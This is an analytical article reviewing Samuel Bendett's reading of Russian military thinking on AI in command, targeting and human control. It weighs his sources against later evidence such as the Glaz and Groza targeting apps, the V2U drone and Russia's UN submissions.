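# Samuel Bendett on Russian thinking about AI in command, control and decision-making

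## Who is Samuel Bendett, and what does he base his reading of Russia on?

Samuel Bendett is an American analyst of Russian military technology who specializes in drones, robots and artificial intelligence (AI). He reads what Russian officials, officers and defense scientists publish in Russian. He uses these sources to work out what the Russian armed forces want AI to do, inside weapons and in the headquarters where commanders decide what to attack.

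Samuel Bendett works in American defense research and writes largely for readers in that field. He is an adviser in the Russia Studies Program at CNA, a research center that the US government funds to serve the Navy and other defense agencies. He is also an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and a senior associate at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), both Washington think tanks. He held all three posts in August 2026, according to CNAS's *Russia Technology Expert Says Ukraine's Drone War Erased the Front Line* (2026). His staff biography, CNA's *Samuel Bendett*, also lists native fluency in Russian, degrees from Tufts and Brandeis, and earlier jobs at the National Defense University and for the US Congress.

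Bendett's account of military AI rests on a handful of texts. The first is a public talk from June 2020, transcribed in CNAS's *Transcript from Russian Advances in Military Automation and AI* (2020). Bendett (2021), in *Russian Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research, Development, Test & Evaluation (RDT&E)*, a set of webinar slides, gave the definitions he has kept using. A month later, Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*, surveyed the whole Russian field for the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Eight people wrote that survey, so its judgments are not his alone. Two more texts followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. *Russian military debates AI development and use* (Bendett, 2023) is a short paper for the Azure Forum, an Irish security institute, and CNAS's *The Role of AI in Russia’s Confrontation with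 the West* (2024) is a report under his name only.

### How a headquarters chooses a target

Suppose a reconnaissance drone films six trucks under some trees, twelve kilometers behind the front. At about the same time, a listening post picks up a burst of radio traffic from roughly the same spot. Somebody in a brigade headquarters has to work out whether the trucks and the radio belong together, whether this is a command post or a field kitchen, whether civilians live nearby, which guns can reach it, and whether the shells would be better used elsewhere. The commander then orders the guns to fire, and the drone returns to check the result.

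Command and control, or C2, is the people, procedures and systems through which commanders understand a situation, make decisions and direct forces. The targeting cycle is a narrower sequence of finding a target, deciding whether to strike, striking it and checking the damage. Speed matters because targets such as trucks can move before they are hit. Russian officers call a system that links sensors, commanders and long-range weapons for this purpose a reconnaissance-strike contour.

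Decision support is software that gathers and analyzes data and recommends options, while a person makes the choice. In the brigade headquarters it might match the film to the radio burst, move the trucks to the top of a list and propose a battery. Some of that needs no AI. Nadibaidze (2022), in *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy*, defines automation as giving a machine a task to perform by a set sequence of actions or rules, which makes the machine fairly predictable. A rule that sends every radio transmitter to the top of the list is automation, whereas a program that has learned from thousands of hours of film to tell a command vehicle from a bread van is AI and will sometimes make mistakes that nobody anticipated.

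A human is in the loop when the system cannot complete an attack until a person approves it. In the 2020 talk for CNAS, Bendett said that in the official Russian version, the AI analyzes the situation and offers the best option "so that the human in the end can push the red button." An officer in a hurry may approve whatever appears first on the screen. AI can also operate in the weapon itself, after the headquarters has finished its work. Meduza's *Forget ‘The Terminator’* (2026) reports that a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, and that Ukrainian investigators concluded no human had picked its final target.

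### Digitization and intellectualization

Bendett organizes much of what he says about C2 around two terms from Russian military writing, digitization and intellectualization. In the 2021 slides, he defines digitization as the "widespread introduction, development, and application of information technology in the military." Intellectualization is the widespread adoption of AI that can perform "creative functions that are traditionally considered the prerogative of a person."

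An outsider could in principle check the first by counting things such as data radios, digital maps and tablets in artillery batteries. The second is a claim about the future. For it to hold, AI across the forces would have to do work that officers regard as creative, such as forming a plan from patchy and contradictory reports. Bendett also treats intellectualization as still to come, calling it "eventual" in the 2023 paper and "impending" in the 2024 report. When it comes, he writes, people might mostly monitor the battlefield, review robotic systems' decisions and oversee the issuing of attack commands. In June 2024 he told Fox News that the Russian military keeps this reduced human role "sort of on the horizon," and that some of the statements behind it predate the invasion.

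Edmonds and colleagues point out that neither word has an official definition; the wording comes from professional military writing. They also report an older description of intellectualization, from 2008, which refers to "intelligent" systems that human experts build and store in databases beforehand. Bendett's slide combines this description with the later one. An army could meet the 2008 description with the expert systems of the 1980s, which apply rules written by people, but the later description requires machines that do an officer's creative thinking. A Russian author who reports progress in intellectualization might therefore mean either.

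Russian writers also do not all treat digitization and intellectualization as successive stages. Bendett described a drive from one to the other in an April 2022 Defense One column, which CNAS excerpted as *Russia’s Artificial Intelligence Boom May Not Survive the War* (2022). But the 2020 article by O. V. Maslennikov and others that Edmonds and colleagues cite calls intellectualization a component of digitization in its title. Nadibaidze found that "robotization," "intellectualization" and "digitalization" were used as alternative names for a long-running process of automation. The two stages are a useful way to sort Russian ambitions, but Russian writers do not use the terms that consistently.

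Some Russians are also irritated by how loosely the term "AI" is used. Fink (2021), in *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare*, reviews an article by V. M. Burenok, a reserve major general, who complains of a "fashionable tendency" to call any system with simple programmed commands AI. Burenok says real AI must make decisions under serious uncertainty, learn by itself and adapt. He thinks this is harder to achieve in C2 than in weapons, because combat situations do not repeat and nobody can write algorithms for all of them. He concludes that automation in a headquarters so far only prepares the initial information on which the commander bases decisions.

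### Who speaks in the Russian sources

Bendett told his 2020 audience that everything in the talk was public and "extrapolated from the Russian language media." The 2021 report used a wider range of sources: laws, official statements, product information from industry, military journals and conference proceedings. The eight people who wrote it had already published more than twenty biweekly newsletters on Russian AI. Its military chapter relied more on Russian news reports than its chapter on government did, and Fink, one of the eight, describes the media coverage of particular AI weapons as "breathless" and serious analysis as scarce. For the 2024 report, Bendett relied mainly on public statements, announcements and analyses in Russian-language media, including work by serving and retired officers, scientists and academics around the Defense Ministry.

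These people do not speak with equal authority. President Vladimir Putin and his ministers set policy. When Putin said in December 2020 that AI would never replace humans and should serve as their "faithful assistants," he was stating policy, or at least the policy he wanted heard, and not describing any machine. Ministry documents bind subordinates more directly than such remarks do. The two that matter most to Bendett are a robotics program launched in 2014 to run through 2025, which remains classified, and the ministry's concept on weapons with AI, adopted in July 2022 and public since March 2023.

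Below them come the officers and scientists who write for *Military Thought*, the journal of the General Staff. Colonel-General Vladimir Zarudnitsky, head of the General Staff's academy, argued there in January 2021 that a shift from human control of military robots toward greater autonomy is inevitable and that Russia must plan for it. Such an article shows what a very senior officer is willing to endorse in front of his colleagues, though it is not an order. Burenok heads the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences and used to run the Defense Ministry's 46th Central Research Institute, both of which study which weapons to develop and buy. According to Fink, more than a decade before her review he led research on an idea about precision strikes that later entered Russian doctrine. His arguments about AI may also enter doctrine, which makes him a better guide to future procurement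 than most journalists, but not a guide to what units have now.

The Russian statements most widely quoted in English come from the Advanced Research Foundation, which Russia set up in 2012 as its counterpart to DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for speculative technology. In 2016 its director, Grigoriev, predicted a war of "operators and vehicles" in which soldiers no longer shoot at each other. In 2020 its deputy director, Vitaly Davydov, said that robots would gradually replace human fighters because they act faster, more accurately and more selectively. These are forecasts from people whose job is to promote and test new technology, at a foundation that does not command troops. Putin also spoke in 2020, and a reader who saw only his remarks would get a different impression of Russia from one who saw only Davydov's.

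Bendett's military sources mostly leave out Russian experts who write about international relations. European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023) describes two separate expert communities that only occasionally overlap. One writes in military journals about technical and operational matters, and the other writes in international-relations journals about diplomacy and arms control. An analyst of military AI will naturally spend more time with the military journals.

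### What the method can and cannot establish

Bendett is fairly open about the weak points in his evidence, the most obvious of which is secrecy. In the 2024 report for CNAS, he writes that the 2014 robotics program "no doubt discusses" autonomy and AI, which is a reasonable guess about a document outsiders cannot read. In the 2023 paper, he adds that Russian institutions have probably privately updated some of the arguments he cites. A less obvious weakness is that many of those who write and talk about AI in Russia do not necessarily understand it, according to Edmonds and colleagues, who asked technical specialists at CNA to help them judge what some reports meant.

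Far less about Russian military AI has appeared in public since 2022, Bendett told Jacobsen in *How Ukraine Became the World’s Most Recorded War*, a December 2025 interview. Finding anything new can take a VPN or access to semi-restricted sources. Russian papers on the subject are now generally superficial, and one might spend three quarters of its length summarizing Western writing about American or NATO programs. The ministry announced a center for military AI in 2022, and he has heard nothing of it since. So he has to "extrapolate and assume" that if Ukraine is pursuing a use of AI, Russia is "certainly" doing so too, which he finds consistent with what Russian officials said before the war. The inference is plausible, since the two armies face the same jamming and the same large volume of drone video, but "certainly" is too strong. Russia's motive to develop a use of AI doesn't show how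 far it has got, and the officials' statements are now several years old.

The war has also cast doubt on the older material. In 2020 Bendett cited the growth of the Russian drone fleet, from about 140 aircraft in 2012 to more than 2,000, as a sign that Russia could expand production and use of such systems. Early in the invasion he wrote a column titled "Where Are Russia's Drones?", whose summary in Defense One's *Author Archive* refers to "scant evidence" of the military's hard-won skill with unmanned aircraft. In the April 2022 column he also found no overt evidence of AI in Russian decision-making, but added that this did not prove its absence. A year later he wrote that prewar public statements about work that was partly opaque and classified had led to an impression that the military was advancing technologically. The prewar sources also gave little warning of small first-person-view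 drones, which the pilot steers through an onboard camera and which are now widespread at the front. Bendett told Jacobsen that Russians barely discussed them before 2022.

Such material is good evidence of what Russian institutions care about and how they argue. If officers return year after year to AI as an aid to the commander's decision, that is good evidence of a priority. If a general and a weapons scientist disagree in print about whether a machine could ever replace the commander, that is evidence that the question is open among them. Readers can also date and compare such statements to see when a position changes. The statements cannot show whether a system works under jamming, how many units have it, or what a secret order permits a crew to do with it.

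Agreement among Western analysts gives only limited support to Bendett's reading, because they may have read the same few officers. Nadibaidze worked from media reports, official speeches and Russian military journals, much as Bendett does. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) compares Chinese and Russian academic debates. Checking Bendett's reading requires a different kind of evidence, and he has had to rely on such evidence himself. He told Jacobsen that the Russians do not publicly acknowledge the V2U, the Russian drone that Ukrainian reports most often connect with AI, and that what he knows about it comes mainly from Ukrainian sources.

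## What does Bendett say Russia wants AI to do in command and targeting, and how much is in use?

In his 2020 talk for CNAS, Bendett said that Russia's national defense management center, at the top of the Defense Ministry, would soon get an AI assistant. The center tracks everything from weapons production to the health of individual soldiers, and the assistant would sift large amounts of text and imagery to help the staff make the best decision. Edmonds and colleagues report that Sergei Shoigu, then defense minister, said in December 2019 that Russia had built a system to predict wars. Officers enter the details of a past campaign, such as how many ships, aircraft and missiles took part in the attack on Yugoslavia, and the system warns them like an "alarm clock" when a similar force gathers elsewhere. Shoigu said it also recommends a response. Edmonds and colleagues found little information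 on how the system encodes a war or learns from one, and there are few campaigns like the attack on Yugoslavia for it to learn from.

At lower levels of command, the ministry wanted AI in the networks that assign targets to weapons. In a June 2019 exercise, one such network linked S-400 and Pantsir air defense systems with aircraft and Black Sea forces to defend Crimea against a simulated attack by 70 cruise missiles. Human operators ran the system. According to Edmonds and colleagues, the ministry expected AI to eventually find targets and distribute missile strikes by itself.

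The AI that Bendett described as leaving the "red button" to a human would be installed in aircraft, helicopters and tanks to advise the crew. The Su-35S fighter already has computers that merge its information channels and give the pilot "intellectual support" in acquiring targets and maneuvering. The Pantsir reportedly ranks incoming targets by danger and recommends ways to defeat them. It is hard to tell from such descriptions how much of this is AI, since a computer can merge data feeds by fixed rules.

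Bendett said that in Syria the Russians flew more drone sorties than crewed ones for the first time, and that the drones designated targets, helped control airstrikes and corrected artillery fire. He called them the "eyes and ears" of the military and a key part of the reconnaissance-strike contour. A later CNA newsletter described such contours as key to Russian tactics in Ukraine. A contour can work without AI, because people can watch the video and pass on the coordinates, but AI becomes attractive when there is more video than they can watch.

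The boldest of these projects was Marker, a ground robot that the Advanced Research Foundation was using as a testbed. Its operator would only designate the target. Marker would then find its own way across the terrain and choose and fire whichever of its weapons suited the job, with small drones scouting and attacking alongside it. The headquarters assistant would instead make proposals for a person to approve.

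### Why Burenok thought command would be harder

Burenok's 2021 article, which Fink reviewed, gives a reason to expect machines to take over some of these jobs long before others. Combat situations do not repeat, so nobody can write rules for all of them, but a weapon's task is narrow. A missile seeker, for example, faces much the same problem each time it must pick out a ship against the sea.

One objection is that this argument fits older software better than neural networks, which learn from examples and can often handle cases nobody wrote a rule for. They do need suitable examples, though. Bendett's 2023 paper reports a similar worry among people at the ministry, who argue that a network trained on experts' knowledge and official manuals would miss the risky, inventive solutions a commander may find under pressure. That worry is weaker now because the general-purpose language models of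 2026 have learned from far more than manuals, but good examples of wartime command decisions are still scarce.

Burenok sees a possible role for AI in headquarters. He lists "optimal target distribution" among the priorities worldwide, meaning software that would rank targets and help plan what the troops do next. He also lists five unsolved problems, including turning human reasoning about combat into working programs and getting a machine to understand an informal order from someone whose life is in danger. He expects AI systems to stay narrow, because building one that could do everything a person does would take too much work for too little benefit. If he is right, AI should be used first to recognize objects and guide weapons. Ordinary automation would meanwhile speed up the routine calculations of command, and the commander's own judgment would change last.

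### The big system and its smaller successors

In the CSIS study *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, CSIS fellow Kateryna Bondar examines what Russia has built. Like Bendett, she reads Russian military journals and official statements. She also followed more than 150 Telegram channels and groups where volunteer engineers and military developers discuss their equipment, and drew on conversations with Ukrainian military sources. These additional sources make her study a better check on Bendett than another reading of *Military Thought* would be.

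Russia's largest plan for command is the automated command and control system (ACCS), which would connect sensors, headquarters and weapons at every level. Work began in the early 2000s with technical standards, and in 2013 the ministry adopted Astra Linux, a Russian operating system, as the common platform. The AI component would forecast how far and how fast an attack would advance and what losses to expect. It would then outline alternative courses of action for both sides, and the commander would choose.

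No complete ACCS has reached tactical units. CSIS attributes this more to organization than to technology. The state institutes in charge are good at missiles and jamming equipment but lack the people and working methods to develop modern software. They still rely heavily on paper questionnaires to find out what a new system should do.

An earlier tactical system, ESU TZ, performed worse than its publicity suggested. Russia's arms exporter displayed it in Abu Dhabi in 2021, and a Russian military weekly wrote that it had succeeded where the American Future Combat System had failed. Edmonds, Bendett and their colleagues reported the weekly's claim without endorsing it. According to CSIS, the system had unreliable data links in the field, worked better in some units than in others, and was vulnerable to jamming.

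Since then Russia has put more effort into smaller programs for particular tasks, especially for drones. CSIS cites a colonel in Russia's unmanned forces who says drones carry out up to 80 percent of fire missions. In August 2025 Defense Minister Andrei Belousov announced Svod, a system meant to give tactical commanders a shared view of the battle. *Russian SVOD and Tactical C2 Integration*, from the NATO-affiliated command and control center C2COE, describes it as combining reconnaissance feeds, maps and unit status on a protected network. CSIS considers it unclear whether Svod is new or a reworking of earlier projects.

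Trials in Russian units were due that fall. *Russia to Deploy 'Svod' AI System on Battlefield*, from the Ukrainian outlet 112.ua, puts the end of testing in December 2025. *Russia Is Rolling Out an AI Command System Called “Svod”* (2026), from UNITED24 Media, also Ukrainian, still described Russia as preparing to deploy the system early that year. Both headlines call Svod an AI system, but a shared map of unit positions doesn't require AI, so the label means little without evidence of what the software works out on its own.

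According to Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, the state armaments program for 2027–2036, which the Kremlin finalized in December 2025, envisions AI in command systems as well as in many weapons. Riddle's *Artificial intelligence in the Russian army* describes the automation of whole command processes as purely theoretical. It argues that AI could even widen the gap between the army's equipment and its officers, who lack the training to use what they have.

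### One strike with Glaz and Groza

The software that Russian units do use is more basic. For much of the war they marked targets in AlpineQuest, a map app for hikers, and streamed drone video over Discord, a chat platform for gamers. In early 2025 a copy of AlpineQuest containing spyware circulated among the troops. Glaz ("eye") and Groza ("thunderstorm"), two programs by an unknown developer, do some of the same work but are designed more for military use. Pilot versions apparently reached combat units in early 2024, and by August 2025 both programs were fairly widespread. Glaz runs on tablets and the controllers of commercial drones, while Groza runs on the laptops and tablets of the people directing artillery fire.

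Suppose a drone team finds the six trucks under the trees. CSIS describes the sequence that would follow.

| Step | What happens | Person, automation or AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Marking | The pilot sees the trucks, places the crosshair on them and clicks once. | A person finds and selects the target. AI could do the finding. |
| Coordinates | Glaz takes the position from the drone's telemetry and sends it to a teammate's tablet running Groza. | Automation |
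| Ballistic calculation | Groza shows the target on its map and uses stored firing tables to calculate the range and the direction and angle of the barrel. | Automation |
| Firing | The fire direction officer receives the finished instructions and sends them to the gun crew, who fire. | People decide and act. |
| Correction | The pilot moves the crosshair to where the first round landed, and Groza converts the miss into new settings. | A person judges the miss, and automation does the sums. |

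The second step is mostly geometry. If a drone is 300 meters up and its camera points 30 degrees below the horizontal, the center of the picture is about 520 meters ahead on flat ground (300 divided by the tangent of 30 degrees). The firing tables likewise give the same settings every time for the same gun, shell and distance.

So none of the five steps needs AI. The team would need it if they wanted software to notice the trucks unprompted, tell whether they belonged to a command post or a field kitchen, or judge that the shells would be better used elsewhere. With Glaz and Groza, people make those judgments. The pilot makes them when he marks the trucks, and the officer can still hold the mission back.

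Even so, CSIS reports that the programs cut the time from detection to impact from hours to a few minutes by replacing manual orientation and voice reports. The figure is a general one, without timings from particular units, so the exact saving is uncertain. But if it is roughly right, automation without AI made strikes much faster, so a fast Russian strike is poor evidence that AI was involved.

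### Software that sees and software that reads

According to CSIS, Russian specialists rate military AI for processing images, sound and other sensor data at technology readiness levels 6 to 9, and military AI for processing language at levels 1 to 3. NASA devised the scale, which has nine levels. At level 1, researchers have observed the basic principles, and at level 3 they have shown in the laboratory that the idea can work. At level 6, a prototype has worked in realistic conditions, and at level 9 the finished system has worked successfully in actual use.

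A rating of 6 to 9 thus covers anything from a promising prototype to equipment in daily service, and it doesn't show how many units have the equipment. The low rating for language is easier to believe, since Russian authors have less reason to invent a weakness, although a researcher looking for funds might. But that rating seems inconsistent with Bendett's 2023 paper, in which Russian military thinkers listed language processing among the technologies that had already found military uses.

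CSIS cites an analysis that found commanders spent more than 55 percent of their planning time drafting, presenting and approving documents. Software that could read reports and draft orders would save much of that time. CSIS found no certified Russian military system in use for these tasks.

Russia has tools and data for computer vision. A state aviation research center gives defense companies free use of Platform-GNS, a program for training neural networks to recognize objects. In mid-2025 Belousov also ordered a single database of the losses that drones inflict on Ukrainian forces. It links each pilot's video to a personal number, so instructors can follow the pilot's progress and results are harder to falsify. The footage is also used to train AI. Some of these details come from a ministry video of Belousov visiting a command post in August 2025. CSIS thinks the video was probably propaganda,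 so the database may work less smoothly than it shows.

Ukraine started earlier, and Bendett told Jacobsen that its systems had collected about two million hours of battlefield video by December 2024. In early 2025, Russian military scholars estimated that their own forces were one and a half to two years behind Ukraine in software for managing drones. The new database may help Russia catch up in target recognition, because thousands of clips can train a program to recognize a truck from above. The clips are much less useful for training it to choose targets as a good commander would, because they show only the strikes that someone chose to make.

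### Bendett's judgments against the evidence of 2025 and 2026

In the 2024 report for CNAS, Bendett wrote that it was difficult to estimate whether the Russian ministry had used AI-enabled systems in Ukraine. That was fair given the evidence then, but it is now out of date for drones. Bondar (2026) concludes in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Russia has likely used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found a computer capable of running AI software but none of the communication parts an operator would need to control the drones. In flight, the drones appeared to select targets independently and to use visual markings to coordinate as a group.

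A missing radio link shows only that nobody could steer the drone after launch. The case that it was autonomous also relies on its computer and how it behaved in flight. All this evidence comes from one side in the war, although wreckage is harder to fake than a press statement.

Bondar is skeptical about other Russian drones, which makes her conclusion about the V2U more persuasive. An operator of the Lancet, a Russian attack drone, described an AI feature called "Ira" that takes over in the final approach. But Ukrainian specialists who reviewed footage of a Lancet hitting a naval drone thought a person had probably steered it to the end. Kronshtadt, a drone manufacturer, had promoted swarms and an AI-assisted operator's workstation since 2021, but Bondar found no confirmed use of the swarms. The Kronshtadt Orion drones that Ukrainians recovered and examined lacked the advanced computing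 that onboard AI usually needs.

Bendett has also revised his own view. In the December 2025 interview with Jacobsen, he described "limited, small-scale uses" of AI-enabled drones by both sides, with people overseeing the decision to attack. He said most drones were still under human control. He had seen no fully autonomous swarms, and he attributed this to jamming and other countermeasures on the battlefield. Bondar goes further on the V2U, but the two accounts are compatible if such drones are a small part of the Russian fleet.

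Bendett's caution about command has held up better. T2COM (2025), a US Army command, reported in a paper on the war's lessons that Russia had used battlefield AI primarily to analyze data. Data analysis is decision support, but it could mean anything from sorting video to recommending a strike. CSIS describes forecasting and planning software as a Russian goal, and warns that public information is only a limited basis for judging what headquarters already use.

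In his 2023 paper, Bendett also described public writing by Russian military academics as "relatively mute" on generative AI, which produces text or images. Russian specialists have since assessed language software in some detail, but when Bendett spoke to Jacobsen he still found most papers on military AI superficial. Developers seem to have moved faster than the journals. Bondar reports in both of her studies that Russians are adapting open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, for military use, including the American Llama, the French Mistral and the Chinese Qwen.

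That claim goes further than the evidence supports. The CSIS study on command relies heavily on trends in the civilian job market, where more than a third of AI vacancies mention systems that let a language model search a collection of documents. From this it predicts that the military "will likely pull from the same civilian stack." Some Russian staff officers may well already be using an adapted foreign model to summarize reports, but neither study documents a case in which such a model helped choose a target.

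## Does the Russian military intend to keep humans in control of AI?

Officially, the Russian military intends to keep humans in control of AI. In the 2020 talk for CNAS, Bendett said the military's stance was that a human "will always be a part of the decision-making cycle." In the same talk, he read out a ministry wish list for robots that recognize targets, use weapons and work in groups independently. Three years later, Bendett found officials still writing that the final decision belongs to the human commander. But he also reported that some Russian experts think their military intends to move entirely from human to machine decisions, with people mostly monitoring.

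Bendett reconciles the two positions by assigning them to different periods. In his 2024 report for CNAS, he writes that in Russian military thinking, humans stay "firmly in the loop" for now but technology will eventually replace them. Some Russians do talk this way. At the Army-2022 arms forum, a speaker named Yelistratov described the Defense Ministry's approach to AI. He told TASS, the state news agency, that "a war of the future is a war of machines," but called the present a transition period in which soldiers' own training still matters. Putin, however, said AI would never replace humans.

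Davydov's prediction about robot fighters, made to the news agency RIA Novosti on April 21, 2020, is one of the best-known statements of the long-term expectation. Atherton (2020), in *Robots Will Replace Soldiers In Combat, Says Russia*, took it to mean that the change was only a matter of time. Bendett quoted the prediction in 2020 and again in 2023. Nadibaidze's Foreign Policy Research Institute study notes that Davydov also told the agency that machines would always need people to set their tasks and control their actions, which both Atherton and Bendett left out. He was predicting that robots would replace soldiers in combat, and an army of robots under human officers would fit everything he said. His statement is therefore weak evidence that Russia wants machines in command.

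### What Russia has told the UN

Bendett writes that the ministry's 2022 Concept "enshrines human control over many aspects" of military AI. In the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), the legal analyst Gerald Mako describes the Concept as internal guidelines on human accountability. Neither description includes a rule about when a person must approve an attack.

Russia's submissions to the UN are more specific. In 2024 Russia set out its position on lethal autonomous weapons, and in 2025 it applied much of the same wording to all weapons and military equipment with AI. In June 2026 it restated the main points in a working paper (Russian Federation, 2026).

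The most concrete requirement in the 2024 and 2025 texts is that "a human operator or the upper-level control system" should be able to change how a weapon operates or switch it off. Russia does not define the upper-level control system. If it can be another computer, one machine supervising another would meet the requirement.

Russia also holds the official who assigns the mission and orders the weapon's use responsible for it. That official should understand the system and decide whether and how to use it. Beyond this, each state may choose its own forms of control, and these need not be direct. Russia lists several:

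- making the weapon more reliable
- limiting its types of target
- limiting how long, where and on what scale it operates
- testing it in real operating conditions
- allowing only trained people to operate it
- supervising its production and disposal

Some of these would restrain a weapon even when nobody is supervising it. A drone that can attack only radars, within a small area and for twenty minutes, can go wrong in fewer ways than one without those limits. Reliability fits the list less well, because making a weapon do what its designers intended more often doesn't enable anyone to stop it.

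None of this requires a human in the loop. An officer could choose an area, launch the weapon and let software pick each target, as long as someone or something could still intervene. Bendett told his 2020 audience that Russia's position at the UN always highlights the human in the loop. The later submissions support only a weaker commitment to having a responsible official and a way to switch the weapon off. They fit better with another guess he made in that talk, that Russia would give autonomous vehicles very specific missions that they could not deviate from.

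Russia defines other terms loosely too. In 2024 it defined a lethal autonomous weapon as a fully autonomous unmanned device "other than ordnance" that carries out missions "without any involvement of the operator." Read strictly, this definition might exclude any weapon that a person launches. It might also exclude drones that explode on their targets, if Russia counts them as ordnance.

Russia rejects "meaningful human control," a standard proposed by other states, arguing that the phrase has no basis in law. In 2025 Russia also rejected "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability," although reliability comes first on its own list of control methods. This looks evasive, but it doesn't prove that Russia plans to remove humans from control. Mako points out that the United States also considers the existing laws of war sufficient for autonomous weapons.

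Russia's 2025 submission also lists ways to reduce risk, including giving priority to AI that gathers and processes information for military decisions. Russia thus treats decision support as one of the safer uses of AI, which is true only if the person receiving the advice can judge it.

### Does AI need a commander's experience?

Some Russian military academics doubt that a machine could ever know what a commander knows. In the 2021 CNA survey, Edmonds and colleagues trace a version of this argument to a 2018 article by Burenok and two coauthors. Bendett's 2023 paper reports the worry that a network trained on manuals would miss a commander's inventive solutions. It also reports that people at the ministry expect this gap to last because a commander has been learning all his life from everything around him, and that experience "does not fit into any computer program in principle." On this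 view, AI may calculate quickly and precisely, but it remains limited.

This is a reasonable criticism of a network trained on manuals, but it does not justify the words "in principle." Programs that learned the board game Go by playing against themselves, without copying human games, found strong moves that experts had not considered. War is much harder to practice this way, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, while a simulated battle is only as good as its designers' assumptions about jamming, morale and mud. The academics may be right about the practical difficulty for a long time. But engineers can work on a shortage of good examples, and commanders also have gaps in their experience. Few of the officers who invaded Ukraine in 2022 had any experience of an army full of small attack drones.

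Even if the argument were right about what machines can do, it would not settle who should have authority. An army might let an unimaginative program control its air defenses because it reacts faster than the crew, yet refuse to let a brilliant one order a strike because a program cannot be court-martialed. Putin gave a moral reason for withholding authority in 2020, when he said that AI could not be president because it has no heart, soul, compassion or conscience. Better training data would not overcome that objection, though it would satisfy an officer whose only objection was that machines lack experience.

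Some Russian writers expect people to hand over more of the work to AI. Bendett reports that ministry researchers regard setting goals as a human prerogative "today," but think AI could take over more human functions as it grows. Edmonds and colleagues, citing a 2021 *Military Thought* article by three colonels, write that if a country connected its separate AI systems in a single information network, those systems could find targets, make decisions and strike by themselves. Such speculation usually ends with machines fully replacing people in tactical operations. This scenario requires a working network of the kind Russia planned with the ACCS, but not a computer with a lifetime of experience.

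### Approval under time pressure

Bendett's main doubt is whether human control is compatible with the speed of combat. In 2020 he said it was unclear how Russia would reconcile the two when threats and decisions take "nanoseconds." That is an exaggeration, but a person's approval can become a formality even at much slower speeds.

Suppose software in a headquarters recommends a new target every 10 seconds, and an officer needs 60 seconds to check each one properly. Six recommendations arrive every minute and the officer checks one, so after ten minutes 50 are waiting. If he takes them in order, he will get to the newest one about 50 minutes later, when the target may be gone.

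Keeping up takes six officers, which is the checking time divided by the time between recommendations (60 ÷ 10). Six officers have no slack, so they will fall behind whenever a difficult case takes two minutes or one of them leaves the room.

The headquarters could assign more officers, if it has them. It could weaken the checks so that one officer keeps up by spending 10 seconds on each target, which may be long enough to recognize a truck but not to find out whether civilians live nearby. Or it could delegate, by letting the software attack certain kinds of target without an officer's approval. Less obviously, it would also be delegating if the software showed the officer only the most promising target each minute. He would then check every strike carefully, but the software would have filtered out five out of six targets without him seeing them.

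Russia's UN position permits all of these. A person still formally makes the final decision when checks are weaker, and limiting the types of target is one of Russia's own methods of control. None of the three UN texts sets a minimum time for considering an attack, and the 2026 working paper describes speed as a main advantage of AI, "including in information analysis and in decision-making."

The problem is less acute in most Russian units today. With Glaz and Groza, a pilot picks each target, so recommendations cannot come faster than people can handle them. There is also no point in approving six targets a minute for artillery that can engage only one. But in air defense, the enemy decides how many missiles arrive and when. Bendett worried about operators who face simultaneous threats on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. If Russia stops having a person approve each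 target, it is more likely to start with air defense than with an artillery headquarters.

### How firm is the official line?

The best reason to believe Russian officials is that Russians also express caution to each other. Burenok and his coauthors published their doubts in a Russian journal on weapons and economics, whereas diplomats may want to reassure foreigners. Nadibaidze quotes Sergei Abramov, an industrial director at the state arms conglomerate Rostec, who said in 2019 that many of its weapons could choose a target. He added that a person must be "100% certain" the target is right before switching a weapon to fully autonomous mode. Arms makers usually have more reason to boast than to warn, although Abramov was also saying that a fully autonomous mode exists.

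Nadibaidze also mentions the memory of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a satellite warning of an attack to be a false alarm. If the commander who orders a weapon's use is responsible for what it does, he also has a more selfish reason to distrust one that chooses for itself.

There are also strong reasons for doubt. Nadibaidze points out that Russian diplomats at the UN called lethal autonomous weapons a technology of the future, while in 2021 Shoigu announced that Russia had begun producing robots able to fight autonomously. Shoigu may have been exaggerating, but the V2U drone is stronger evidence. If Ukrainian specialists are right that it has no link to an operator, nobody could intervene after launch, and Russia has used a weapon that seems to break its own stated rule. The V2U would comply only if its own computer, or another drone's, counted as the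 "upper-level control system."

Russia's conduct in negotiations hasn't helped its credibility. Its Foreign Ministry opposes "any artificial prohibitions" on developing autonomous weapons. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, many states and observers attributed Russia's opposition in the 2022 UN weapons talks to a politically motivated reluctance to achieve anything of substance. Russia also objected to a declaration on maintaining human control that other states announced in Paris in 2025, saying that such texts were based on the Western idea of "responsible" AI. Russia could oppose a treaty and still keep its officers in charge, but outsiders would have little to check.

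Human control also doesn't guarantee restraint. Mako describes Russian drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, which lets the pilot see the target and abort the attack until the end of the flight. He reports that Russian forces have used these drones to attack civilians deliberately. By his figures, short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in Ukraine in 2025. Many of those deaths happened while a person was watching the screen, so requiring a human in the loop would not have prevented them.

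Rivalry with other countries may weaken the official line more than Russian enthusiasm for robots does. Edmonds and colleagues found a "sense of inevitability" in Russian discussions that military systems will become completely autonomous. They wrote that this appears to come from how Russians perceive American and Chinese intentions. An officer who wants to approve every strike may still give that up if he believes his opponent has done so and will fire first. Bendett writes in the 2024 report that the further behind Russia feels, the more risk it may accept in deploying AI.

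Edmonds and colleagues inferred a motive from prewar writing, and a Russian general may also find it convenient to blame the United States for something he wants anyway. But if Edmonds and colleagues are right, Russia's commitment to human control depends partly on what its officers believe about foreign programs, and those beliefs may be wrong. An American official who had read only the first half of Davydov's interview could also form mistaken beliefs about Russia.

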